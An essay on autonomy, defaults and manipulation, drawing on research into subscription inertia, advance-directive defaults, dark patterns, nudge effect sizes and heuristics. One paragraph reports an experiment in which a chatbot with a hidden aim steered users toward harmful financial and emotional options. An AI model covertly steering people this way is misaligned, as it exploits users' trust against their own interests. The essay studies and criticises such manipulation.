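Millions of people have contracts like those of the gym members, for films, newspapers, software or home security. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a large American payment card network to find out how many still want what they are paying for. When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, subscribers usually have to give the seller the new details. For that month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it. A card's expiry date is unrelated to whether its owner still wants a subscription, so a jump in cancellations in that month would suggest that many subscribers had been paying out of inertia.

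A study of about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services found that, at every service, the loss of subscribers jumped when payment cards were replaced. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers who remained fell by about 2 percentage points. Around the time a card was replaced, it fell by about 8 points a month for two months. Some subscribers may have moved their payments to another card, but spending on petrol and groceries with the new cards soon returned to its earlier level, which suggests that most people kept using the same account.

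Einav and colleagues could not tell whether people forgot their subscriptions or avoided the effort of cancelling, so they estimated a separate model for each explanation. In the forgetting model, subscribers to a typical service made an active decision in only about 18 per cent of months, and inertia raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87 per cent over what fully attentive customers would have paid. In the effort model, the average increase was 120 per cent.

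The effect of inertia varied widely between the services, which the researchers could not name. In the forgetting model, inertia added 14 per cent to the revenue of one service and 230 per cent to that of another. The second service's typical customer stayed for 14 months but would have left after 4 if she had been paying attention. People who had used their cards to borrow cash showed more inertia than others. Economists treat such borrowing, which is expensive, as a sign of low financial sophistication.

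These estimates don't account for how automatic renewal affects who subscribes in the first place. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew automatically, so some customers foresee their own inertia and stay away. Those who do sign up presumably foresee it less well. The researchers also cite a survey in which nearly 90 per cent of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

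Einav and colleagues think people probably fail to cancel subscriptions more because they forget than because cancelling takes effort. If so, many subscribers lack effective autonomy in a straightforward sense, because they would cancel at once if they noticed the charge, and their failure to do so can be explained without any change in their values. Effort is harder to judge, even when companies don't make cancelling hard on purpose. A subscriber who finds cancelling a nuisance may have decided that avoiding it is worth a few dollars, or may have been meaning to cancel for a year.

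Agreeing to automatic renewal can be an autonomous choice, and many customers may like not having to think about it. But a customer usually wants the service to continue only while she still values it, and inertia keeps her subscribed after that. Ending subscriptions by default can also harm customers. About a fifth of the people who dropped a subscription for two months or more came back to it during the 25-month study, and some of those who lapsed when their card changed may never have meant to leave. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring customers to renew actively every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue from inertia. People who want the service would not have to confirm it every month.

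### Defaults in advance directives

An advance directive is a document in which people state what care they want if they become too ill to say so. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real directives to 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases, mainly lung cancer and chronic lung disease. They randomly assigned each patient to one of three forms. One had comfort-oriented care already marked, another had life-extending care marked, and the third left the choice blank. Patients could change a marked choice by crossing it out and initialling another. Gorin and colleagues rely on this study in their argument about patients without settled preferences.

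Halpern's team later ran a larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), of 492 seriously ill patients from 20 clinics, most of whom had cancer. The table shows what percentage of patients who returned a completed form chose comfort-oriented care.

| | Comfort marked in advance | Nothing marked | Life extension marked in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 experiment (94 patients) | 77 | 61 | 43 |
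| 2020 trial (264 patients) | 63.5 | 49.5 | 37.5 |

Because the forms were assigned at random, the groups should have had similar wishes. This suggests that in the 2013 experiment, about 43 per cent of patients would have chosen comfort whichever form they received, about 23 per cent would not have chosen it even when it was marked in advance, and the remaining third went along with the form. In the 2020 trial, about a quarter of patients went along with the form. Defaults also affected choices about particular treatments. In 2013, 54 per cent of patients declined a feeding tube when refusal was marked in advance, compared with 26 per cent when acceptance was marked.

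*Structuring healthcare advance directives* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment with 179 people with advanced cancer in China. Comfort was much less popular there, but marking it in advance doubled the share who chose it, from 16.3 to 32.6 per cent. The patients knew that their answers would not affect their treatment, and each group had only 43 to 50 people. Listing an option first without marking it did not make patients more likely to choose it as their general goal. This makes it less likely that order alone explains Halpern's results, since his forms also put the marked option first.

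Effort is unlikely to explain the choices of patients who returned the American forms, since crossing out one option and initialling another takes seconds, while making the form valid required two witnesses or a notary. Advice is also a doubtful explanation, because a nurse had told patients that the kind of form they received would be random, although some may still have taken the mark as a recommendation. The mark seems more likely to have given patients a reference point, or to have brought reasons for the marked option to mind first.

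After patients in the 2013 study returned their forms, a researcher telephoned them to explain the defaults and offer them a chance to change their answers. Only two of 95 reconsidered, and neither submitted a different choice of care. Halpern and colleagues concluded that many patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life and are content to be guided. But when the researcher called, the patients had already signed a witnessed document that would stay in force if they did nothing. That document had become the new default, so their reluctance to change it may partly be another case of status quo bias.

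The 2020 trial found no difference between the groups in quality of life, place of death, hospital costs or days spent alive outside hospital. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern says that the team had expected comfort defaults to bring some benefits, and concludes that patients' choices about care do not necessarily reflect "deep-seated, well-ordered values". These results limit the harm the defaults can have done but don't rule it out. Relatives deciding for a patient may take the form as her considered wish, even though a third of such choices would have been different on another form.

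Asking patients to think harder may not help much. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, a randomised trial with seriously ill hospital patients, compared people encouraged to deliberate with people made to answer intuitively. The two groups made similar choices about life support in four imagined situations. Perhaps their first answers already expressed what they wanted, or the encouragement was too weak to make them work out anything new.

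Patients given the blank form also face a default, because American doctors usually try to extend life when a patient leaves no instructions. Yet 61 per cent of those who filled in the blank form in 2013 wanted comfort instead. Patients who prefer comfort but never complete a directive therefore risk getting care they would refuse. In the 2020 trial, 228 of the 492 patients who agreed to take part did not return a legally valid form. Some may have died, become too ill or changed their minds, but others probably meant to return one and kept putting it off.

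## When others exploit a bias: nudges, manipulation and dark patterns

Researchers decided which kind of care to preselect on Halpern's forms, and companies that sell subscriptions decide that a contract will renew until the customer cancels it. In both cases, people's inertia affects what they get, and so does someone who can predict and use that inertia. Beauchamp and Childress count an action as autonomous only if no controlling influence determines it. An influence that works through a bias is hard to classify because it leaves every option open and need not involve a threat or a lie.

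Philosophers have proposed several tests for when such an influence amounts to control by someone else. Two invented cases help to compare them.

A cancer doctor gives her patients an advance directive with comfort-oriented care already marked. She thinks most of them would want it, and she knows some will accept whatever is marked. She tells them they can cross out the mark, but not that it tends to sway people. Martin, who cannot decide between comfort and more time, leaves the mark in place. Grace leaves it too, although on a blank form she would have chosen care to prolong her life.

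An online shop lists headphones for $90 below a ten-minute countdown clock and the words "Sale ends soon". The price never changes, and the clock restarts whenever somebody reloads the page. Dana had planned to compare prices that evening, but she buys the headphones with two minutes left on the clock.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, such as cognitive biases. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what affected the decision. People who persuade others with reasons or coerce them with threats do so openly. Victims of manipulation find out later, if at all, and then feel "played". A manipulator can lie, but can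 also use true information, for instance by choosing a convenient frame or anchor.

The countdown clock is manipulative by this definition because the shop is lying about the deadline to make Dana hurry. The doctor's marked form is a less clear case. Susser and colleagues do not regard nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels work openly and help people reflect. They do think it plausibly manipulative to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, because this exploits a bias outside the customers' awareness. The form resembles the food placement more than the labels. Susser and colleagues also say that a greater benefit can justify manipulation, so the doctor might still be right to use the form.

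Whether an influence counts as covert depends on what has to be hidden. Martin can see the mark, but not that it is likely to sway him. If seeing the mark is enough to make the influence open, hardly any default is manipulative. If he also has to understand its effect on him, many more influences are covert, including a doctor's reassuring tone of voice. Requiring manipulation to be intentional excludes some of these, since a doctor who speaks warmly out of habit is not trying to steer anyone.

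Some manipulation also seems to happen openly. A website may label the button for refusing an offer "No thanks, I enjoy paying more". Customers can see what the seller is doing, but some may still be too embarrassed to click. Susser and colleagues would call this a failed attempt at manipulation, because people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide. Experiments that disclosed a nudge, described below, give reason to doubt how well people do this.

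*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, objects that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Suppose Dana had already compared prices and meant to buy the headphones that day. The false clock would have hurried a purchase she was going to make anyway. The shop would have behaved just as badly, but the decision would still be her own and serve her wishes.

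### Influence that is easy to resist

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if it leaves all the options open and the person could effortlessly resist it if she did not want what it encourages. She must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers. Neither the influence nor her situation may seriously weaken those abilities, as time pressure, stress, distraction and submission to authority can. Nobody has to announce the influence, because people with settled goals tend to sense when they are about to act against them. When a policy affects a whole group, Saghai applies the test to the group's average member.

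Saghai reserves the word "nudge" for influences that people can easily resist, and calls those that work through mental shortcuts but are hard to resist "behavioural prods". Patients in the American Medicare programme who receive a generic drug unless they ask for the brand name can easily resist this default, provided that asking carries no penalty. A television advertisement in which a monotonous voice reads out a drug's side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people is harder to resist, because the pictures distract viewers from the words. Saghai thinks marketers often prefer prods, since a company trying to maximise profit has little reason to restrain itself.

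The false clock fails because it deceives Dana and puts her under time pressure. A truthful ten-minute deadline might fail too, even though it hides nothing, because it would still rush her. An ordinary sale that ends on Sunday leaves customers plenty of time to think.

Crossing out a mark takes seconds, so a calm patient with a firm wish could easily resist the doctor's form. But many people with advanced cancer are anxious, and they may be reluctant to contradict a doctor they depend on. Saghai also appeals to ego depletion, which later replications did not support, but his test does not depend on it. Many of the patients who went along with Halpern's forms may never have wanted to resist them, so their compliance does not show that they were unable to.

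Martin has no preference about her care, so she cannot be said to want something other than what the form encourages. Saghai accepts that his test does not apply to people like her. In a reply to critics, Saghai (2013) reworded the condition so that it depends on whether the person can easily resist the attempt to influence her, without mentioning what she wants. The form's influence on Martin could meet the reworded condition, but being able to resist does little to protect someone who sees no reason to. Saghai also argues that some choices, including certain ones about the end of life, are so important to directing one's own life that even an easily resisted nudge may interfere too much.

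### Feeling alienated on learning of the influence

A third test depends on the person's own attitude. Felsen and colleagues quote Blumenthal-Barby's view that the relevant question is "the person's attitude towards the influence" that leads her to a decision. If she feels controlled by a bias, or alienated from the decision it produced, her autonomy is diminished. Most people do not notice their biases, so the test has to concern how they would feel if they learned of them. Frankfurt and Dworkin ask whether people endorse the desires that move them, and Blumenthal-Barby asks much the same about how a decision came about.

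Dana would probably feel cheated if she reloaded the page and saw the clock restart at ten minutes. Grace might be upset to learn that a mark on a form had settled how doctors would treat her when she could no longer speak. Martin might be relieved that someone had made a start for him.

*The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* reports that people whom researchers actually nudged felt no less autonomous than others. People who only imagined a nudge felt slightly less autonomous, but only if the researchers explained the nudge to them. In *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications*, members of the public read about conversations between doctors and patients, and generally rated the doctor's approach more favourably when it included a nudge. In a case about hospice care, they considered the patient equally autonomous with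 or without the nudge.

So a doctor's default would probably alienate few patients, but that is weak evidence that they chose freely. Someone who has already signed a form has a reason to be content with it, and a skilful manipulator would leave victims comfortable. Patients' reactions also depend on what they learn: Grace may not mind if she hears only that the form had a default, but object strongly if she hears that she would have chosen the opposite on a blank one. The alienation test is most informative when people know both how the influence worked and what they would have done without it, but it is usually impossible to know what a particular person would have done.

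### Prior licence

People also decide in advance whose influence to welcome. Felsen and colleagues call this pre-authorization, which means giving someone preferential access to one's decisions, usually because that person shares one's values or has trusted expertise. A woman who pre-authorizes her sister's advice on money examines it less sceptically than a stranger's, which saves her effort. Felsen and colleagues argue that her sister's influence may even promote her autonomy, because it reflects her own view of whom to rely on. They suggest that people could pre-authorize their own biases in the same way. Someone who knows that she never gets round to booking check-ups might be glad for her clinic to take advantage of her inertia by booking them for her.

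Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, tested whether people judge influences by their source. They asked Americans to imagine an influence on how they voted or ate. In the voting story, which 403 people read, the influence came from either a close friend who shared their outlook or an acquaintance whose outlook they did not know. In the eating story, which 428 people read, a phone app changed their habits by either sending messages with reasons for eating well or flashing subliminal pictures of healthy food. Readers found an influence less manipulative when it offered reasons and when it came from a source aligned with them. How welcome they found the app depended more on who was behind it than on whether it gave reasons, even though subliminal pictures are among the most hidden forms of influence.

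Dana did not give the shop permission to hurry her. If she had come to trust it over years of honest dealing, the false clock would be worse, because she would be less likely to check it. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also point out that pre-authorization usually develops gradually, as trust between friends does, so a person may not realise that she has granted it. They distinguish people's autonomy from their perception of it, and treat a person's welcoming an influence as only a rough sign that it is legitimate.

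Martin trusts his doctor's knowledge of how long patients live with each treatment and how ill they feel. That trust doesn't obviously cover how he should weigh an ill month against a comfortable one. He can extend it to that question by asking what she would do in his place, but if she simply marks the form, she assumes an authority that he may never have given her.

| | The doctor's marked form | The shop's false clock |
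|---|---|---|
| **Hidden influence** (Susser and colleagues) | Plausibly manipulative, since patients see the mark but not its effect | Manipulative, since the deadline is a lie |
| **Easy resistance** (Saghai) | Passes for a calm patient with a firm wish, doubtful for a frightened one | Fails, because of deception and time pressure |
| **Alienation** (Blumenthal-Barby) | Grace might feel alienated, Martin might not | Dana probably would |
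| **Prior licence** (Felsen and colleagues) | Covers medical advice, but perhaps not the trade-off between comfort and time | None |

The clock does badly on every test, so we can condemn it without choosing between the tests. The form is harder to judge because the doctor means well and her patients differ. She could improve on all four tests by telling patients what the mark is for.

### Disclosing the nudge

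If a nudge works only while people are unaware of it, disclosing it would protect their autonomy but make it useless. *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce, Hagmann and Rajpal, 2015) tested whether a default still works when people are told about it. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive with either comfort or longer life preselected. Some learned about the default before they answered, and others learned afterwards and could then revise their answers. The default still affected what people chose.

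Later experiments with real money had similar results. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) gave students money to keep or contribute to climate protection, with a high contribution set as the default. The default raised contributions, and explaining its purpose or likely influence did not significantly change this effect. Yavor Paunov, Michaela Wänke and Tobias Vogel (2019) found that explaining how a default works can even make it more effective.

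These findings are convenient for the doctor, who could be open about the form and probably still see many patients choose comfort, but they are less reassuring about patients' control. Some people may go along with a disclosed default because they approve of it or take it as honest advice. Others may want to correct for it but not know how. If Grace learns that the mark draws people towards comfort, she still can't tell how much of her own leaning towards comfort comes from it. This is a problem for the claim that an influence stops being manipulative once people know about it, because people can know about a bias without being able to allow for it.

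Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar (2016) also found that disclosure did little to weaken defaults, but that prompting people to state their preferences could help. This suggests that Grace's doctor would do better to ask what matters most to her before handing over the form, so that she has something of her own to compare with the mark. However, the evidence comes mostly from choices with much lower stakes, and Martin would have less to say.

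### Experiments on dark patterns

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested them on a large sample of Americans who thought they were taking a survey about privacy. At the end, participants learned that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, which they could refuse. The plan would be free for six months and then cost a monthly fee.

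In the control group, participants simply accepted or declined. The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options" instead of a plain refusal, and asked further questions of anyone who tried to decline. In the aggressive version, people who kept declining also had to view screens about identity theft, each with a forced wait, and then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to refuse. No one paid anything, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. Strahilevitz (2022) summarised the results for California's privacy regulator.

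| Version | Accepted the plan (%) | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11 | 11 |
| Mild | 26 | 25 |
| Aggressive | 42 | 37 |

Because people were randomly assigned to a version, about 11 in every 100 in each group would presumably have accepted a straightforward offer. On that assumption, and using the stricter figures, the design accounts for at least 14 of every 25 acceptances under the mild dark pattern and at least 26 of every 37 under the aggressive one. More than half of the people who accepted under either dark pattern would therefore have refused if refusing had been simple, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they wanted the plan.

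The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version did not. The mild version is therefore more troubling by the alienation test. It more than doubled acceptances among people who seemed not to mind, possibly because they never realised what had happened.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual techniques. Hiding information, asking trick questions and requiring extra effort to refuse worked best. Messages urging people to act now, which resemble Dana's countdown clock, did not increase acceptances, so a tactic intended to manipulate can have little effect.

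People accepted the plan about as readily at a high monthly fee as at a low one. In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspect that many participants did not believe they would ever have to pay. In their own experiment, 2,500 people in Britain reviewed the website of BeanStocks, an invented investment product. A pop-up window then invited them to invest at least £10, and anyone who accepted went straight to a payment page. Some people saw a neutral offer, while others saw a faint grey "Reject" button, an offer that was awkward to refuse, or wording that shamed people for refusing.

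These dark patterns also raised acceptances, but the payment page reduced their effect. A person who clicks "accept" and then backs out when asked for a card number had probably not decided to buy, and the extra step gives her a chance to notice that. Sites that store customers' card details remove that chance. Zac and colleagues found only weak evidence that income, education or age makes people more vulnerable, but Luguri and Strahilevitz had found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. If everyone is vulnerable, a general ban like the one in the European Union's Digital Services Act makes more sense than special protection for a few groups.

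Chatbots can also steer purchases through conversation. Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones with an AI system. Some talked to a neutral system and others to one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, 62.3 per cent of those who talked to the manipulative system shifted towards the harmful option, compared with 35.8 per cent of those who talked to the neutral one. Giving the manipulative system a list of psychological tactics made it no more effective (59.6 per cent). Participants rated options in set scenarios rather than spending their own money, so the figures may overstate the effect in a real shop.

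### How strong nudges are

Critics who fear that nudges control people tend to assume that nudges are powerful. A meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), covering more than 200 publications and over two million participants, seemed to support this assumption. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about two-thirds.

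Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies can be too high. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this in their data. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same studies with statistical models that correct for this bias and found an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 52 per cent. Nudges that provide information or reminders seemed to have essentially no effect on average. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

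Corrections like this depend on assumptions about unpublished studies. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided this problem by obtaining all the trials that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies, 126 in total, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the targeted behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Few of the government trials changed a default, so they mostly show that letters and reminders have small effects.

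The effect of even a strong default can weaken over time. Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions is the best-known success of nudging, because it greatly increases the number of people who join. But James Choi and colleagues (2024) tracked what happened afterwards, including people leaving their jobs and withdrawing their savings, and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run contributions by only about 0.6 per cent of income.

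An average across hundreds of different interventions is a poor guide to any one of them. The mild dark pattern swayed about 15 people in 100 and the marked advance directives about as many or more, while many reminders affect almost nobody. The size of an effect also doesn't show how much control the intervention involves. A default might sway a third of patients because they are content with either option, while a trick question might catch only one customer in a hundred but get her to agree to something she meant to refuse.

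### Health apps

Patients generally expect doctors to put their health first, and shoppers expect shops to want their money, but users of commercial health apps are both patients and customers. They use the apps to take charge of their own health, while the companies profit from subscriptions, advertising and data. In *Health as a Means Towards Profitable Ends*, Marijn Sax, Natali Helberger and Nadine Bol (2018) argue that a company can exploit its users' concern for their health to sell them things, and that this may count as an unfair commercial practice.

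Suppose Dana has asked a running app to help her exercise every day. At 9 p.m. it sends a message that her 40-day streak will end at midnight. The message uses her reluctance to lose something, but it serves a plan she made and asked the app to help with. A button below the message offers a paid plan that would protect her streak on days she misses. The company is now using the same reluctance to make a sale, which Dana never asked for. She may not notice the change, because she listens to the app as she would to a coach.

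Pre-authorization therefore gives app companies an advantage that shops usually lack. Niker and colleagues found that people welcomed the healthy-eating app mainly when they trusted the organisation behind it. The researchers think people may come to treat their apps in general as pre-authorized sources. An app can also learn when a user is most easily swayed, for example just after she has missed a target. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". The company said it had never used such detection to target advertisements.

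An app can also use the data it records to serve the user's own goals. Niker, Felsen and colleagues describe Moment, an app that tracks people's phone use with their permission. It gives them feedback and can remind them of the limit they set, but blocks the phone only if they ask it to. Users have authorized both the source and the method of influence, and they can ignore the reminders.

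## When shortcuts help people govern themselves

A choice is not less autonomous just because a heuristic produced it. Shortcuts misled Ruth into refusing a drug that would have served her and Dana into buying headphones in a hurry. But the woman who trusts her sister's advice on money also uses a shortcut, and she may manage her money better by her own standards than she would alone.

### Simple rules that beat complex ones

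Until about 1970, the word *heuristic* usually meant a useful way of solving problems that logic and probability theory could not handle. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer want to recover that meaning. They call a shortcut ecologically rational if it exploits a pattern in the setting where people use it. People can then ignore information with little loss of accuracy, and may even be more accurate.

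Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had not heard of San Antonio. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain the result by the recognition heuristic, in which someone who has heard of only one of two cities infers that it is the larger. The inference often works because large cities are in the news more. The sample was tiny, though, and recognition cannot explain the whole result, because the Germans who knew both cities also answered correctly.

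In a larger test, 22 Chicago students judged hundreds of pairs of German cities. When they had heard of only one city in a pair, they chose it 90 per cent of the time on average.

An invented example of three sisters in Paris shows how knowing less can help. They must pick the larger city in pairs drawn from Germany's 100 largest. The youngest has heard of none, so she guesses and gets half right. The eldest has heard of all 100 and gets 60 per cent right. The middle sister has heard of 50. When she has heard of only one city in a pair, she picks that one and is right 80 per cent of the time. When she has heard of both, she does as well as the eldest, so she gets more right overall.

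| Cities the middle sister has heard of | Pairs | Chance of a right answer | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two | 2,500 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Both | 1,225 | 60% | 735 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 50% | 612.5 |
| Total | 4,950 | 68% | 3,347.5 |

She beats the eldest because recognition is a better guide for her (80 per cent correct) than further knowledge (60 per cent). If the two were equally good, knowing more cities would always help.

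The recognition heuristic has held up well as a description of quick guesses about matters like city size, but less well as a general account of judgement. Richter and Spaeth argue that people treat recognition as one clue among several rather than letting it decide their answer. People also seem to know when recognition is useful. In *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory*, participants relied on it more when judging city populations than distances, for which it is a poorer guide. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* criticises the city task as too mundane to show how people cope with real uncertainty.

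The rule's accuracy varies too. Sascha Serwe and Christian Frings found that German tennis amateurs' recognition of players' names predicted 73 per cent of the 2003 Wimbledon matches to which it applied, slightly better than the official seedings. Thorsten Pachur and Guido Biele found that recognition predicted 71 per cent of matches in the 2004 European football championship, while rankings predicted at least 85 per cent. Pachur and Ralph Hertwig found that when people have heard of just one of two infectious diseases, that disease is the more common one only about 60 per cent of the time, so patients who judge their risks this way do little better than chance. This is because newspapers report on rare, deadly diseases as well as common ones.

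*Toward an Ecological Bioethics* (Morar and Skorburg, 2016) cites a rule for judging which heart attack patients are at high risk. Patients are high-risk if their systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) is below 91. Among the others, those under 62.5 years old are low-risk, and older patients are high-risk only if their heart is beating abnormally fast. Gigerenzer and Peter Todd wrote in 1999 that this rule classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

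That claim has a narrow basis. Leo Breiman and colleagues derived the rule in the 1980s by running an algorithm on the records of about 200 patients at one hospital, and treatment has changed greatly since. Doctors now usually estimate these risks with longer scores, such as GRACE, which uses eight pieces of information. A similar rule uses an abnormal heart tracing, chest pain and a few other signs to decide which patients with chest pain need a bed in a coronary care unit. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, report that it outperformed a much more complex statistical model.

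Simple rules can therefore work well in medicine, but researchers built and tested these rules using patients' records. Patients' own shortcuts have rarely been tested in a similar way. According to Amoretti and Lalumera, a doctor's shortcut is likely to be accurate when illnesses follow stable patterns, the information is reliable, and unusual cases are rare. During a flu epidemic, for instance, a doctor who thinks of flu first because she has just seen ten cases will usually be right. Ruth's shortcut did not meet these conditions. One neighbour's bleed is weak evidence of how often the drug causes bleeding, and Ruth already had figures based on many patients.

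### If biases are everywhere

Morar and Skorburg discuss heuristics in their reply to Blumenthal-Barby's framework of four dimensions of autonomy that biases can damage. They object that her working definition of a bias is one-sided, because it almost always treats biases as harmful. She mentions only in passing that heuristics may sometimes help people understand a decision. The definition matters because someone who thinks biases are sometimes useful may try to use them, rather than remove them as blemishes.

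Morar and Skorburg also worry about the biases taken together. *Biases and Heuristics in Decision Making and Their Impact on Autonomy* lists 19 biases and heuristics, and they expect the list to grow. Many of these work quickly, automatically and outside awareness. If such processes pervade human thought and each one threatens autonomy, perhaps people cannot reliably be autonomous, at least in the sense philosophers have had in mind.

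The recognition experiments show that the objection about one-sidedness is largely right about heuristics. It is weaker for biases, which by definition depart from some standard. But Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that a medical decision can be rational under one theory of rationality and irrational under another, and a shortcut that violates the rules of probability may still serve a person's goals.

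The second worry is more serious, but few people could accept its conclusion. Doctors need to distinguish a patient who has thought about an operation for a week from one who agrees to it while heavily sedated. If neither is autonomous, people would need another word for that difference. Morar and Skorburg don't accept the conclusion either. They want people to harness biases "in accordance with our values" and to design their surroundings for that purpose. People who can do this already govern themselves to some extent.

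### Degrees, thresholds and the biases that count

One reply to the worry that biases threaten autonomy is that autonomy comes in degrees. A decision can pass Beauchamp and Childress's test for autonomy even if a bias has reduced the person's understanding or freedom from control. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, and that false beliefs reduce it most when they concern something central to the decision. She takes from Pugh the idea that some beliefs must be true for a decision to be autonomous at all. For example, a man choosing a vasectomy must know that it will make him infertile, but he doesn't need to know how the body makes sperm.

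The threshold determines whether the decision is the patient's to make. If she meets it, how far above it she is still gives others a reason to help. For example, a patient who does not fully understand her options may be entitled to decide and still benefit from another conversation.

But many small reductions might add up to a large one. Suppose Ruth, as before, considers a stroke four times as bad as a bleed, so that the drug's benefit is worth 12 and its harm 1. If her neighbour's illness leads her to expect 7 extra bleeds, she should still take the drug, because 12 is more than 7. If she is instead overoptimistic about her health and thinks her risk of a stroke is half what it really is, the benefit she expects falls to 6, which is still more than 1. But if she makes both mistakes, she will compare 6 with 7 and refuse the drug.

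Morar and Skorburg are therefore right that looking at biases one at a time can miss their combined effect. But we can learn little about a particular decision from a long list of biases. If Ruth expected only 3 extra bleeds, the same two biases would not change her choice. Other biases might not affect her, or might cancel each other out. Biases damage her effective autonomy when the combined errors lead her to choose against her own values. This limits the objection considerably, although a bias that doesn't change her choice may still weaken her understanding.

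People can also choose to rely on a shortcut, which Felsen and colleagues call pre-authorization. A shopper may know that she always buys the same toothpaste and be glad not to compare thirty others. Her habit is then part of how she governs her life. But her permission covers only the circumstances she had in mind. If the maker doubles the price or halves the size of the tube, she may keep buying it out of habit even though her reason for doing so no longer holds.

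### Deciding with other people's help

People often rely on one another as well as on their own shortcuts. Levy's earlier work looked at faults in individual reasoning, but in *Scaffolding informed consent*, Wilkinson and Levy (2024) argue that people need support from others to make autonomous decisions, and call this scaffolded autonomy. Most accounts of autonomy allow people to ask for advice and then make up their own minds, but Wilkinson and Levy claim that other people can be part of a person's own decision-making.

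Researchers use the term "distributed cognition" for thinking that several people and their tools do together. For example, a crew can dock a large ship safely even though nobody on board has all the knowledge needed to steer it. One partner in a couple may remember birthdays while the other remembers bills, and each may prompt the other's memory. People also tend to think they understand how zips and flush toilets work until someone asks them to explain. The psychologist Frank Keil suggests that they are counting knowledge that other people hold for them as part of their own.

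Wilkinson and Levy think values work in a similar way. Someone may be sure she values equality or independence but have only a vague idea of what it requires in a hard case, so she works it out with people she trusts. Martin, for example, wants both comfort and time but cannot say how much an ill month is worth to him. His wife remembers how he coped with his last treatment and which days he was glad to have had. If they work out together that an ill month is worth half a comfortable one, that figure may express his values better than any he could have reached alone.

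Relational theories of autonomy hold that social relationships help form the abilities autonomy requires, and that some relationships damage those abilities, for instance by teaching women to put themselves last. Wilkinson and Levy accept this but make the stronger claim that there is no sharp line between a person's own ability to reason and the people she reasons with.

If they are right, a choice can be autonomous even if the person would have chosen differently without some influence. Martin might have chosen hospice care if he had not talked to his wife, but that doesn't mean she chose chemotherapy for him. Doctors sometimes try to shield patients from all influence over choices such as abortion, assisted dying and organ donation. Wilkinson and Levy think doctors should protect patients only from unwanted influence, since a choice people make entirely alone may not reflect their values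 well.

To accept this, one need only believe that the memories and questions of Martin's wife help him work out what he wants, not that she is literally part of his deciding. The stronger claim also carries a risk, because a domineering relative could describe pressure as support. Wilkinson and Levy require that the people someone relies on share her values and respect her enough to listen to her, and that she keep the final say. They admit that the same parents might help one patient think and overwhelm another, and that doctors seldom know a family well enough to tell which is happening.

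### Telling helpful shortcuts from harmful ones

It is fairer to compare the choice a person makes using a shortcut with the one she would realistically make without it, and to judge both by her own values, than to compare the shortcut with perfect reasoning. Nobody has perfect reasoning or unlimited time. The shortcut is helpful if it leads to a better choice, or to an equally good one with less effort or worry. It is harmless if the difference does not matter to her. It is harmful if it leads to a worse choice, or if it decides something she would want to decide herself.

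| | "I do what my doctor advises" | "I buy the brand I know" |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful** | Ruth tells her doctor that she dreads a stroke, and takes the drug on his advice despite her fear of bleeding. | A traveller with a headache quickly finds a painkiller that has never upset her stomach. |
| **Harmless** | A patient takes her tablet in the morning because the doctor suggested it, and evening would have suited her as well. | A shopper pays a few cents more for a familiar soap and would not mind if she knew. |
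| **Harmful** | Martin accepts chemotherapy without noticing that his doctor has weighed comfort against time for him. | Someone short of money pays three times as much for a painkiller because she wrongly thinks it is stronger. |

The test works best for rules that people use repeatedly, since a bad rule can help once by luck.

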